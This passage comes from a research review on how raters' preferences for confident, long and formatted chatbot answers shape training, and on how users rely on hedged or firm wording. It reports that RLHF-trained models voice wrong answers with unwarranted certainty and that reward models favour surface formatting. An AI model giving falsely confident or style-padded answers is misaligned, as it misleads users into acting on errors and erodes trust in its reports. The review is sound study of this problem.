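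This is much better evidence that RLHF can lead a model to make a firm statement where it would have admitted ignorance, because the starting model was the same. But the study counted claims rather than rating tone, and in a shop a false "yes" is especially likely to please. The effect may be smaller when developers train on a wide range of questions, with raters who can check some of the answers.

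Some of the firmness may come from earlier training. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) examined four datasets of example answers that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. In three, most phrases about certainty strengthened a claim. The paper also cites research showing that chatbots favour strengthening phrases, and that models do so less without alignment training, the stage that includes RLHF. Another study it cites found that confidence expressed in numbers became better calibrated after RLHF. Training on human preferences probably adds to a model's verbal firmness, but how much is unclear.

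### Hedged, neutral and emphatic versions

No later team seems to have repeated the 2023 experiment with newer models, but Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly in a preregistered experiment, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025). They had a language model rewrite neutral answers in two ways, one with hedges such as "I'm not sure" and one with phrases such as "Undoubtedly", and told it to keep the content the same. The 304 participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how far they believed a factual claim or agreed with an opinion, read the AI's answer, and then rated the claim or opinion again.

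Participants moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged answer, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Neutral answers also made them change sides more often than hedged ones did, but emphatic answers did not reliably do so. The confidence heuristic predicts that emphatic answers persuade most, but perhaps people saw "undoubtedly" as overselling. Participants were also used to neutral answers, since models seldom hedge unless asked.

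The result fits the quality scores from 2023, in which cautious answers did worst and authoritative ones did only slightly better than the baseline. Both findings suggest that an answer loses more by sounding doubtful than it gains by sounding certain. However, Wu and colleagues measured changes in belief, not ratings of quality. Their AI also always got the facts right, so the experiment could not show whether emphasis makes people miss errors.

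Other aspects of tone may matter less. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) tested a chatbot that either complimented people or stayed neutral, and either adapted its stance or kept the same one. Compliments did not significantly change how much people resisted the chatbot's influence, while an adaptive stance reduced resistance from 2.75 to 2.09 on the researchers' scale.

### Advice people liked and advice that helped

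A rater can prefer one style of advice and do better with another. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true. For each claim, they gave a first answer, could ask for advice, and then gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. The researchers wrote the advice by hand in eight styles, used each style for five claims, and had participants rank the styles at the end.

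On average, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. A plain statement of the key evidence and a step-by-step explanation helped most, though Sabouri and colleagues call each the best in different passages. Participants ranked both in the middle and most liked a style that surrounded the evidence with plausible but tangential context, which one participant praised as quick and uncomplicated. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points with that style, which was not statistically significant, and by about 22 with step-by-step explanation. Confidence rose with every style, including one that only asked probing questions and did not improve accuracy.

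The comparison between styles is shaky because each style always came with the same five claims, and some claims may have been easier to correct than others. Also, 65% of the claims were false, so a person who answered "false" every time would have been right more often than participants were on their first guesses. Advice with deliberately absurd details, such as a baseball player who also played underwater ping pong, raised accuracy by about 18 points, possibly because it made people more suspicious of every claim without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. Several styles also left out or distorted information, so they differed in content as well as rhetoric.

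These problems affect the mismatch between preference and accuracy less than they affect the size of each gain. The mismatch is more striking because participants found out after every claim whether they had been right, which people who rate chatbots rarely do, and still did not favour the styles that had helped them most. But they saw only five claims per style, so they had little chance to work out which styles those were. Many said they wanted advice that was short and asked them no questions.

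## What hedging costs an AI answer

Hedging can lower both an AI answer's ratings and people's reliance on it. The *rating penalty* is how much the answer's score or share of votes falls when a hedge is added and the rest of the content stays the same. The *reliance drop* is how much less often people act on the answer without checking it. When hedges lower ratings, training on those ratings pushes a model to hedge less, whether or not its doubt is justified. Lower reliance is a loss only when the answer is right, because hedges are meant to reduce reliance on wrong answers.

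How much doubt should send a user to check depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, L the harm from acting on a wrong answer and k the cost of looking it up. Checking pays when

(1 − p) × L > k

If an answer is 90% likely to be right, checking it is worthwhile only if a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as the trouble of looking it up. That is unlikely for an actor's name but likely for the dose of a medicine. A hedge helps the user to the extent that it shows that the answer's chance of being right is low.

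### How readers treat a missing hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2023. Without special instructions, about 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for it. Phrases of certainty appeared in 20% of answers and phrases of doubt in 14%. The models were right in 53% of the answers that expressed certainty and 32% of those that expressed doubt, while random guessing would score 25%. Their hedges therefore carried some information, but almost half of their firm answers were wrong.

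Zhou and colleagues asked 25 Americans about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was firm or plain, such as "The answer is", and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. Readers evidently took a missing hedge as a sign of confidence, so a model that rarely hedges sounds sure of almost everything. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because participants had only the wording to go on.

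Three more groups of 25 people saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen correctly. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking up the answer instead. One group's AI sounded firm when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong, and that group chose correctly in 97% of rounds.

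In the second group, the AI gave five firm but wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, although by then the AI's wording always showed whether its answer was right. In the third group, the AI hedged five answers that were right. Participants did worse at first, choosing correctly 66% of the time, but then recovered to 98%. False confidence therefore did more lasting damage than needless doubt. The groups were small. Zhou and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones, so the scores are probably too high.

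### Doubt in other languages

People may read a hedge differently in a language where hedging is routine. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to express certainty or doubt in each answer in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. When GPT-4o sounded certain, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The smaller Llama model was wrong in about half of its firm answers across the five languages. GPT-4o's wording also followed local habits. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak, and in Mandarin, 80% were strong.

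All this hedging may not protect Japanese readers. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, who did the capital-city task partly in English and partly in the other language. People reading Japanese relied on 79% of firm openings, compared with 66% for English across all the groups. They were also more likely to rely on hedged openings in Japanese than in English. If speakers of a language often say "I think" about things they know, readers have good reason to discount the phrase as a sign of doubt.

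Rathi and colleagues calculated risk by multiplying the share of firm answers that people rely on by the share of firm answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 0.663 × 0.113, or about 7.5%, in English and 0.789 × 0.149, or about 11.7%, in Japanese. These figures apply only to firm answers. GPT-4o gave fewer of those in Japanese, so the risk per question may differ less between the languages than these figures do. The error rates also come from a general knowledge test, while the reliance rates come from a geography quiz in which nobody saw the answers.

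### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues examined whether raters mark hedged answers down, which the studies of reliance don't show. They searched four datasets of preference pairs that had been used to train an open reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than firm ones. They also slightly preferred plain texts to firm ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters are biased against doubt and not in favour of certainty.

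But the two texts in a pair also differ in content, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse. In the test of the nine models, hedged answers were right much less often than firm ones. Differences in content may also explain some of the low scores that Hosking and colleagues' raters gave to cautious answers.

The reward model provides cleaner evidence. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals, each followed only by an opening phrase, so the replies contained no answer to judge. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, firm ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of the time, far more than the slight preference in the data would suggest. The exact number means little, because unfinished replies are unlike the texts the model was trained on. Still,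 the penalty can only have come from the phrase itself, and a language model trained on such scores would learn to avoid hedging.

This explanation fits how the models write. In the GPT-3 family, the versions without RLHF used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF version used more phrases of certainty.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured both costs, or something close to them, in one experiment. They asked 404 crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, the AI never hedged. For two others, it hedged on a randomly chosen half of its answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other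 ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The answers were otherwise identical.

| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

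First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer correctly more often, but also made them less keen to use the system. Their keenness to use it was the experiment's closest measure to a rating of the answers. People's opinion of the system's competence and honesty hardly changed. Human advisers also lose approval when they say they are unsure.

Impersonal hedges did not reduce people's wish to use the system, and their effects on agreement and accuracy were not statistically significant. That is not enough to conclude that they don't work. The two hedged groups did not differ reliably in agreement or accuracy, and within the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant difference. An impersonal hedge may therefore bring some of the benefit with little or no loss of appeal, but the experiment was too small to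 settle this. In other settings, uncertainty does not always put readers off. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Ratcliff and Wicke (2023) found no overall effect of disclosing uncertainty to readers of science news.

The gain in accuracy depended heavily on the setting. The hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, but they helped because the AI was no more accurate than chance and people could search the web. People in the first-person group reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. People without any AI were the most accurate. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, randomly placed hedges would mostly have led people to check correct answers.

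### What the model's confidence could tell users

Hedges could be much more useful if they matched the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured that estimate from the probability a model assigned to its answer, which users normally can't see. They had people in the United States read the model's answer and explanation and guess how likely the answer was to be right. The questions were multiple-choice for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and short trivia for a version of GPT-4o.

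Steyvers and colleagues used a measure called AUC to compare the models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' internal confidence and between 0.59 and 0.60 for the readers. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the usable information in the models about which answers were likely to be wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated how often the models were right.

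In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and the explanations came in three lengths. For all three models, people were more confident when the wording was more certain. Their confidence also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", but the difference was not reliable. A long explanation can therefore offset some of the drop in confidence that a hedge causes.

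Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that hedges when it should. People's confidence tracked the models' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their final answers on the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They had gone along with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A hedge can warn people that an answer is doubtful, but they need a better source to turn to. Unlike Kim's participants, who had the web, these people had only their own knowledge.

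### Two systems with the same accuracy

An example with mostly invented numbers shows how the two costs can differ. Two systems give the same answers to 100 questions, and 80 of the answers are right. The first system never hedges. The second hedges on 25 answers, of which 15 are wrong and 10 are right. Suppose raters who don't check facts give an unhedged answer 4 points out of 5 and a hedged one 3. Suppose also that, as in the capital-city task, users rely on 90% of unhedged answers and look up 90% of hedged ones, and that looking something up always yields the right answer.

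| | Never hedges | Hedges on 25 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Average rating | 4.0 | 3.75 |
| Answers the user looks up | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong answers the user acts on | 18 | 6 |

The hedging system gets the lower rating, although its users act on a third as many mistakes. Pairwise votes also favor the unhedged system. The two systems give identical replies to 75 questions, so they split those votes evenly. If a hedge lowers an answer's score by 0.7 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the size of the surface-cue effect in the first section's example, the unhedged system wins about 67% of the votes on the other 25. Overall it wins about 54%, a lead of about 29 Elo points, slightly more than the gap between first and eighteenth place on Arena's text ranking in August 2026.

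Single-answer ratings miss the benefit because much of it lies in the answers without hedges. When the second system doesn't hedge, it is right 70 times out of 75, or 93%, compared with 80% for the first. A rater who sees one unhedged answer from each can't tell that the second system's answer deserves more trust. A rater who checked every fact might well reverse the ranking, since the second system at least admitted doubt about most of its mistakes.

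Hedging also makes more work for users, who run 20 extra searches to avoid 12 mistakes, or about 1.7 searches per mistake. If the system placed its 25 hedges at random, the same 20 searches would prevent only four mistakes, or five searches per mistake. Users who can't look things up would gain little from either kind of hedge.

### When people resist a confident AI

Raters in the example favour confidence because they have no opinion of their own. When people do have one, a confident AI may not change it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector, shown as a position on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, and participants answered on the same kind of slider. The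 detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

When the detector called an account a lie, participants placed their own verdicts an average of 19.4 points closer to "true" on a 100-point scale. When it called an account true, they moved only 5.3 points the other way. They departed further from more confident accusations. This made their judgments worse. People who could see the accurate detector's verdicts had an AUC of 0.76 for distinguishing lies from true accounts, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone.

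Some of the growing gap is arithmetic. A participant who ignored the detector and left the slider in the middle would end up about 45 points from a very confident verdict and about 5 from an undecided one. But the same arithmetic applies to verdicts of "true", where the gap did not vary reliably with the detector's confidence. Participants seem to have resisted confident accusations of lying in particular. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and are reluctant to call someone a liar, and that many participants overrated their own ability to spot lies.

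The result shows that people sometimes don't rely on a confident answer even when the confidence is justified. It doesn't show that an accusation in hedged words would have done better, because the detector expressed its confidence as a number and nobody rated its answers. Users may similarly resist a chatbot that firmly tells them something they don't want to believe, though the experiment did not test that.

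### Whether models hedge in the right places

The hedging system in the example helped because 15 of its 25 hedges fell on mistakes. By default, newer models still have trouble placing their hedges this way. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They trained a small program on people's judgments to convert wording into a confidence score, then calculated the calibration error, the average gap between expressed confidence and accuracy.

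On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 mini had a calibration error of 0.48 when it simply answered and 0.34 when the prompt told it to hedge if unsure. The same instruction cut Qwen3-235B's error from 0.30 to 0.19 and raised its AUC from 0.51 to 0.70. The instruction helped both models a good deal, but GPT-5 mini's remaining gap between confidence and accuracy, typically 34 percentage points, would still mislead users badly.

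Moore (2026) reports in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Hedging that follows this pattern leaves out doubt where mistakes are most likely and adds it where the user could safely rely on the answer.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares hedges placed with perfect knowledge of the AI's mistakes with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. When the researchers hedged exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their estimates of how correct the turns were fell by 17 points. Acceptance of the correct turns fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Well-placed hedges therefore reduced reliance mainly where it was harmful.

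The AI's own hedges were less precise, with 29 on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones. They lowered acceptance of hedged mistakes by about 16 points and of hedged correct turns by about 18, but neither change was statistically significant. With so few hedged turns, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but these figures don't suggest that the hedges helped people tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers.

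It is harder to determine how much a well-placed hedge lowers an answer's rating. Zhou's preference data don't separate the effect of hedging from that of answer quality, and Kim's study placed hedges at random. In the 2026 experiment, well-placed hedges lowered people's estimates of correctness only for turns that were wrong. Those estimates don't show how much an overall quality score or a pairwise vote would have changed.

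## Why longer answers win

In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident in the models' answers. Research on persuasion suggests this is because people learn from experience that a strong case takes more words than a weak one, and then treat length itself as a sign of strength. This rule is often sound, because longer answers often do contain more, but it misleads when the extra words add nothing or are false.

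### Length as a sign of strength

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) described two ways of reading a persuasive message. A systematic reader works through the arguments and checks whether they support the conclusion. A heuristic reader saves effort by applying a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right." Chaiken expected people to read systematically when their opinion had consequences and heuristically when it had few.

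She tested this with 183 students. Each read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. He gave two arguments or six, and either praised or insulted undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it. They moved towards his position by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale after six arguments and 1.3 after two. Students who expected to discuss something else moved 2.3 and 1.5 points respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

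This is poor evidence for a rule about length. The extra arguments had their clearest effect on the students with the most reason to pay attention, and for them six arguments may simply have made a better case than two. The effect of the extra arguments also did not differ reliably between the two groups. Chaiken later listed a message's length and its number of arguments among the surface features people base their agreement on.

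Petty and Cacioppo provided better evidence in 1984. As *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) describes their result, people who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. But nine arguments also contain more information than three, which could also explain the difference. *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness* (Pozharliev, 2025) still lists both explanations for why adding arguments makes an advertisement more persuasive.

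Wood and colleagues came closer to separating the two by making the same arguments longer. They gave 120 students two minutes to list facts about preserving the environment and two minutes to list things they had done about it, then grouped them by how much they listed. A week or two later, each student read an interview with a biology student who was not strongly in favour of preservation and gave three reasons. The reasons were either strong, backed by sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak, backed by support such as the opinion of a friend's father. The long versions averaged about 160 words and the short ones between 71 and 83. Pretest readers found the long and short versions about equally strong and easy to understand.

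Students who had listed the least ended up about 1.5 points closer to the speaker's position, on a 15-point scale, after a long version than after a short one. For those who had listed the most, length made a difference of only 0.1 points, but they ended up 1.1 points closer after strong arguments than after weak ones.

Length did not reliably change how convincing or well argued the students rated the message, so it apparently swayed people who did not think the longer message was any better. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) include "argument length equals argument strength" in a list of rules of thumb, and note that people can follow such rules without being aware of it.

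Knowledge may also protect people from the effect of length less than the opinion results suggest. Students rated the speaker as slightly more expert after a long version, and nearly all of that difference came from the students who had listed the most. People who rate an answer are often judging how much its writer seems to know, so this result may be more relevant to chatbots than the change in opinions.

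The study was small, with between 8 and 14 students for each combination of knowledge, length and quality. Length had a statistically reliable effect among the students who knew least, but that effect did not differ reliably from the effect among the other students. The long versions also contained a little more detail, which may have helped the students who knew little.

### Good reasons to prefer the longer answer

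A chatbot's longer answer is often better. A reply that lists six ways to reduce stress is more likely to include one that suits the reader than a reply that lists three. If a calculation is wrong, showing the steps lets the reader find the mistake. In the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, step-by-step explanation was among the styles of advice that most improved people's answers. Some users also ask for detail, which a short answer doesn't give them.

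Detail can also make an answer less useful. Wu and Aji give the example of a detailed but complicated explanation of black holes for an eight-year-old, which may be accurate but unhelpful. Extra text also takes time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word answer takes two and a half minutes and a 200-word one takes 50 seconds. But a rater who compares two answers has to read both, so choosing the shorter one saves her no time. Her vote may therefore reflect the benefits of extra text and miss much of its inconvenience to a user who receives only one answer.

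Some preference for longer answers is reasonable. One way to find out how much is to have people choose between a longer answer and a shorter one that is better in a more important way, such as being true.

### A long wrong answer against a short correct one

Wu and Aji ran this comparison with 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. They left out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that ordinary raters could judge the answers. GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question. One was correct, three contained factual errors, and two imitated the spelling or grammar mistakes of people learning English. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji then checked the answers and edited those that lacked the intended mistakes.

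Twelve answers to a question make 66 pairs. With 40 questions and both orders of presentation, that gives 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowdworkers judged all of them, and the 20 experts judged a sample of 200. Raters could call a tie. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, with every kind of answer starting at 1000.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers, 100 words | Crowdworkers, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
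|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

For crowdworkers, every long answer outranked every short one, whatever mistakes it contained. Halving a correct answer cost it 121 points, while several major factual errors cost it 66. The long answer with major errors therefore finished 55 points ahead of the short correct one. The Elo formula turns that lead into an expected score of

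1 / (1 + 10^((970 − 1025) / 400)) ≈ 0.58

so the badly wrong answer should win about 58% of the time, if a tie counts as half a win.

The errors were easy to spot without medical training. As an example of major errors, Wu and Aji print an answer about stress that recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga. They conclude that crowdworkers do not check facts adequately, but raters who missed these errors probably did not read closely either.

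Some raters may instead have noticed the errors and forgiven them. Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as a judge and had it explain its choices. It sometimes preferred the long answer with major errors to the short correct one even though its explanation mentioned the errors. Overall, GPT-4 still rated the short correct answer well above the long one with major errors (1096 against 861), but below the long one with several minor errors (1206). The human raters' choices don't show whether they also noticed errors and preferred the longer answer anyway.

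Experts reversed the crowd's order, rating the short correct answer at 1029 and the long answer with major errors at 892. That gap gives the long answer an expected score of about 31% against the short one.

Length also affected the experts' ratings, however. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its Elo rating by 133 points with the experts, slightly more than with crowdworkers, and the experts rated the longer version higher for all six kinds of answer. The two groups differed much more in how they treated errors. Several major errors lowered a long answer's rating by 270 points with the experts and 66 with the crowdworkers. Wu and Aji report that the experts were the least biased towards length of all their judges, based on how often each chose the longer answer, but the Elo ratings do not show this.

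### What the ratings leave open

The expert ratings are based on only 200 comparisons across 66 pairs, about three per pair, so very few can have matched a short correct answer directly against a long one with major errors. The 31% is mostly inferred from how each kind of answer did against other opponents. With K at 32, changing one loss to a win moves a rating by 32 points at that moment, so a few changed votes could noticeably alter the expert columns.

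Experts and crowdworkers also hardly agreed on individual comparisons, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.08. Both groups' ratings stayed close to the starting value of 1000, partly because people often called a tie. The crowd rated the short answer with one minor error 32 points above the short correct one. Invented details, such as the name of a meditation guide, may make an answer more convincing, but the gap could also be noise. If so, the long wrong answer's 55-point lead could be noise too, since it is not much larger. The pattern across all twelve kinds of answer is stronger evidence than any single gap.

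The experiment also does not separate the effect of length from the effect of content. GPT-4 wrote the short answers separately, so they probably made fewer suggestions. The crowd's 121 points come to 0.70 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the same as the cue effect in the first section's invented example, but some of that 0.70 is a fair reward for content. Wu and Aji expected a preference for length because the scoring criteria included the level of detail, and a rater who follows that criterion will often choose the longer answer.

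Content may not fully explain why longer answers win. When Wu and Aji had raters score accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, both groups still gave the short correct answer a lower accuracy score than the long correct one, though neither contained an error. This looks like a halo effect, unless raters took "accurate" to include "complete".

A cleaner experiment would give raters the same claims in 50 words and in 100, as Wood and colleagues did with their arguments. It would also need more than two lengths, because going from 50 to 100 words may turn a thin answer into an adequate one, while going from 500 to 1,000 may only make the reader skim. The preference for length could level off or reverse at the lengths chatbots often produce, and Wu and Aji's data cannot show at what length that would happen.

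Wu and Aji's paper appeared in the proceedings of a language technology conference in January 2025, with the same main findings as in 2023. The answers still came from GPT-4, and newer models' mistakes are unlikely to be as obvious as Floga. Raters might miss those mistakes more often, which would give length more influence, but the experiment did not test that.

### Summaries with length controlled

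Length also inflates the measured success of training on human ratings. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a reward model and reinforcement learning to train OpenAI models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Raters then compared the models' summaries with the posters' own.

The trained models learned to write longer summaries than the posters. After controlling for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters still preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time, down from about 70%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the model's lead fell from about 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of it. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and one of the same size trained only to imitate the posters' summaries.

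These raters were more careful than most. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Raters agreed with the researchers in 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Inattention therefore probably doesn't explain the effect of length in this study.

Much of the effect may have been justified, because the researchers defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who hasn't read it, and a longer summary can convey more. When raters scored separate qualities, the trained models did better than the others on all of them, most of all on coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary included.

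One of the published examples shows that a longer summary can add both useful and useless words. A young man asked for advice about a date at the beach. His own summary had 21 words, and the trained model's had 28. The model's version added that the couple would cycle there and that the date was the next day, but it also ended with "Thanks!", which tells the reader nothing. Controlling for length removes the advantage of both kinds of words, so the five points probably overstate how much raters rewarded length for its own sake.

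The task also limited how much length could matter. Stiennon and colleagues used only posts whose original summary had 24 to 48 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. A chatbot answering an open question has no such limit, so differences in length can be much larger.

Another approach is to tell raters how to treat length. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters judged each summary as if its writer had been allowed exactly the number of tokens it used. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, they had to choose the one that made better use of its allowance. Length then had no significant effect on the quality ratings. The project had no comparison group without the instruction, so something else about the task may explain the result. The summaries also had upper limits, from 128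 tokens for a short passage to 384 for longer stretches of a book.

The instruction makes the rater judge whether a longer summary needs its extra words, when she could otherwise reasonably choose the one that tells her more. A person who types an open question into a chatbot and compares two replies has usually set no length limit, so nothing in the task prompts her to ask whether the longer reply needed the space.

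## Formatting, and correcting public rankings for style

Longer chatbot answers usually contain more headings, lists and bold words, so some of raters' apparent preference for length may be a preference for formatting. Most chatbots format their answers with Markdown, plain-text codes such as asterisks around a word, which chat sites display as bold type, headings or bullet points. Formatting is easier to vary on its own than length, but most evidence on human raters comes from records of past votes, where formatting and content vary together.

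### Lists, bold text and emojis in preference data

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting features in several sets of preference data. The table compares 49,865 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors with GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge.

| | Arena voters: preferred | Arena voters: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
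|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Answers with a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Answers with bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Answers with a link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Answers with an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

These shares set a minimum for how often an answer with bold text beat one without it. If no pair had bold text in both answers, Arena's voters chose the bold answer in 7.6 / (7.6 + 4.5), or about 63%, of the pairs where only one answer used it. If some pairs did, the figure would be higher. The minimum is 55% for lists, and 72% for GPT-4 and bold text. These figures also include the effect of anything else that made those answers better, such as their extra length.

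Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favors answers with emojis and links and that people do not. Their human data on emojis are thin, since only about 360 of the preferred Arena answers and 310 of the rejected ones contained one.

They also ran a more controlled test, with GPT-4 Turbo as the only judge. They took answers that contained a feature, removed it, and asked the model to choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. Counting a tie as half a win, it favoured the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis or links about 87%, and the one with a list 76%. Both versions have the same content, so d in the formula for cue bias is zero, except for links, which can be useful in themselves. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 89.5% corresponds to a cue bias of 2.1, three times the bias in the first section's invented example. Nobody showed these pairs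 to people, so the equivalent human figure is unknown.

Reward models also had strong preferences, though not always the same ones. One trained on 700,000 preference pairs from mixed sources chose the bold version 95.5% of the time but the emoji version only 15% of the time.

A reward model can learn to prefer lists or bold text from very little data. Zhang and colleagues took 71,600 preference pairs, deleted the answers that contained the format being tested, and added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in that format and the preferred one had it. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% with 0.14% added (about 100 pairs) and 77.5% with 0.7% added (about 500 pairs). For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. Language models trained on these reward models' scores then used more lists and bold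 text.

The design made the preference unusually easy to learn. The two responses in each added pair differed in only one respect, the preference always went the same way, and the filtered data contained no counterexamples. Real raters disagree about lists and also judge content, so a reward model would probably learn much less from 500 real votes.

### Which raters like formatting, and how much

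Zhang's team chose in advance which features to count. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead searched seven preference datasets for whatever features distinguished the two answers in a pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent each difference using about four of 32 features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the predicted vote, holding the difference in word count constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

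Structured formatting consistently predicted preference across the datasets. Arena's voters chose the first answer 19 percentage points more often when it had more Markdown formatting than when the second answer did, which means the more heavily formatted answer won about 60 votes in 100. In Community Alignment, a dataset about people's values, the same comparison put answers written in paragraphs 48 points behind those with bullet points, or at about 26 votes in 100. One language model wrote all the answers in that dataset, so the result can't come from stronger models using more bullet points, but it could come from bulleted answers offering more concrete suggestions.

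Raters disagreed about bullet points more than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each rater and found that about 18% preferred paragraphs. A model trained on everyone's votes together will learn the majority's preference and apply it to the minority too.

The datasets also conflicted on tone. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive style with jokes, exclamations and emojis. In PRISM, whose participants discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, the largest effect was a dislike of that style. Whether an emoji helps evidently depends on who is asking and about what, which may be why Zhang's overall counts showed so little.

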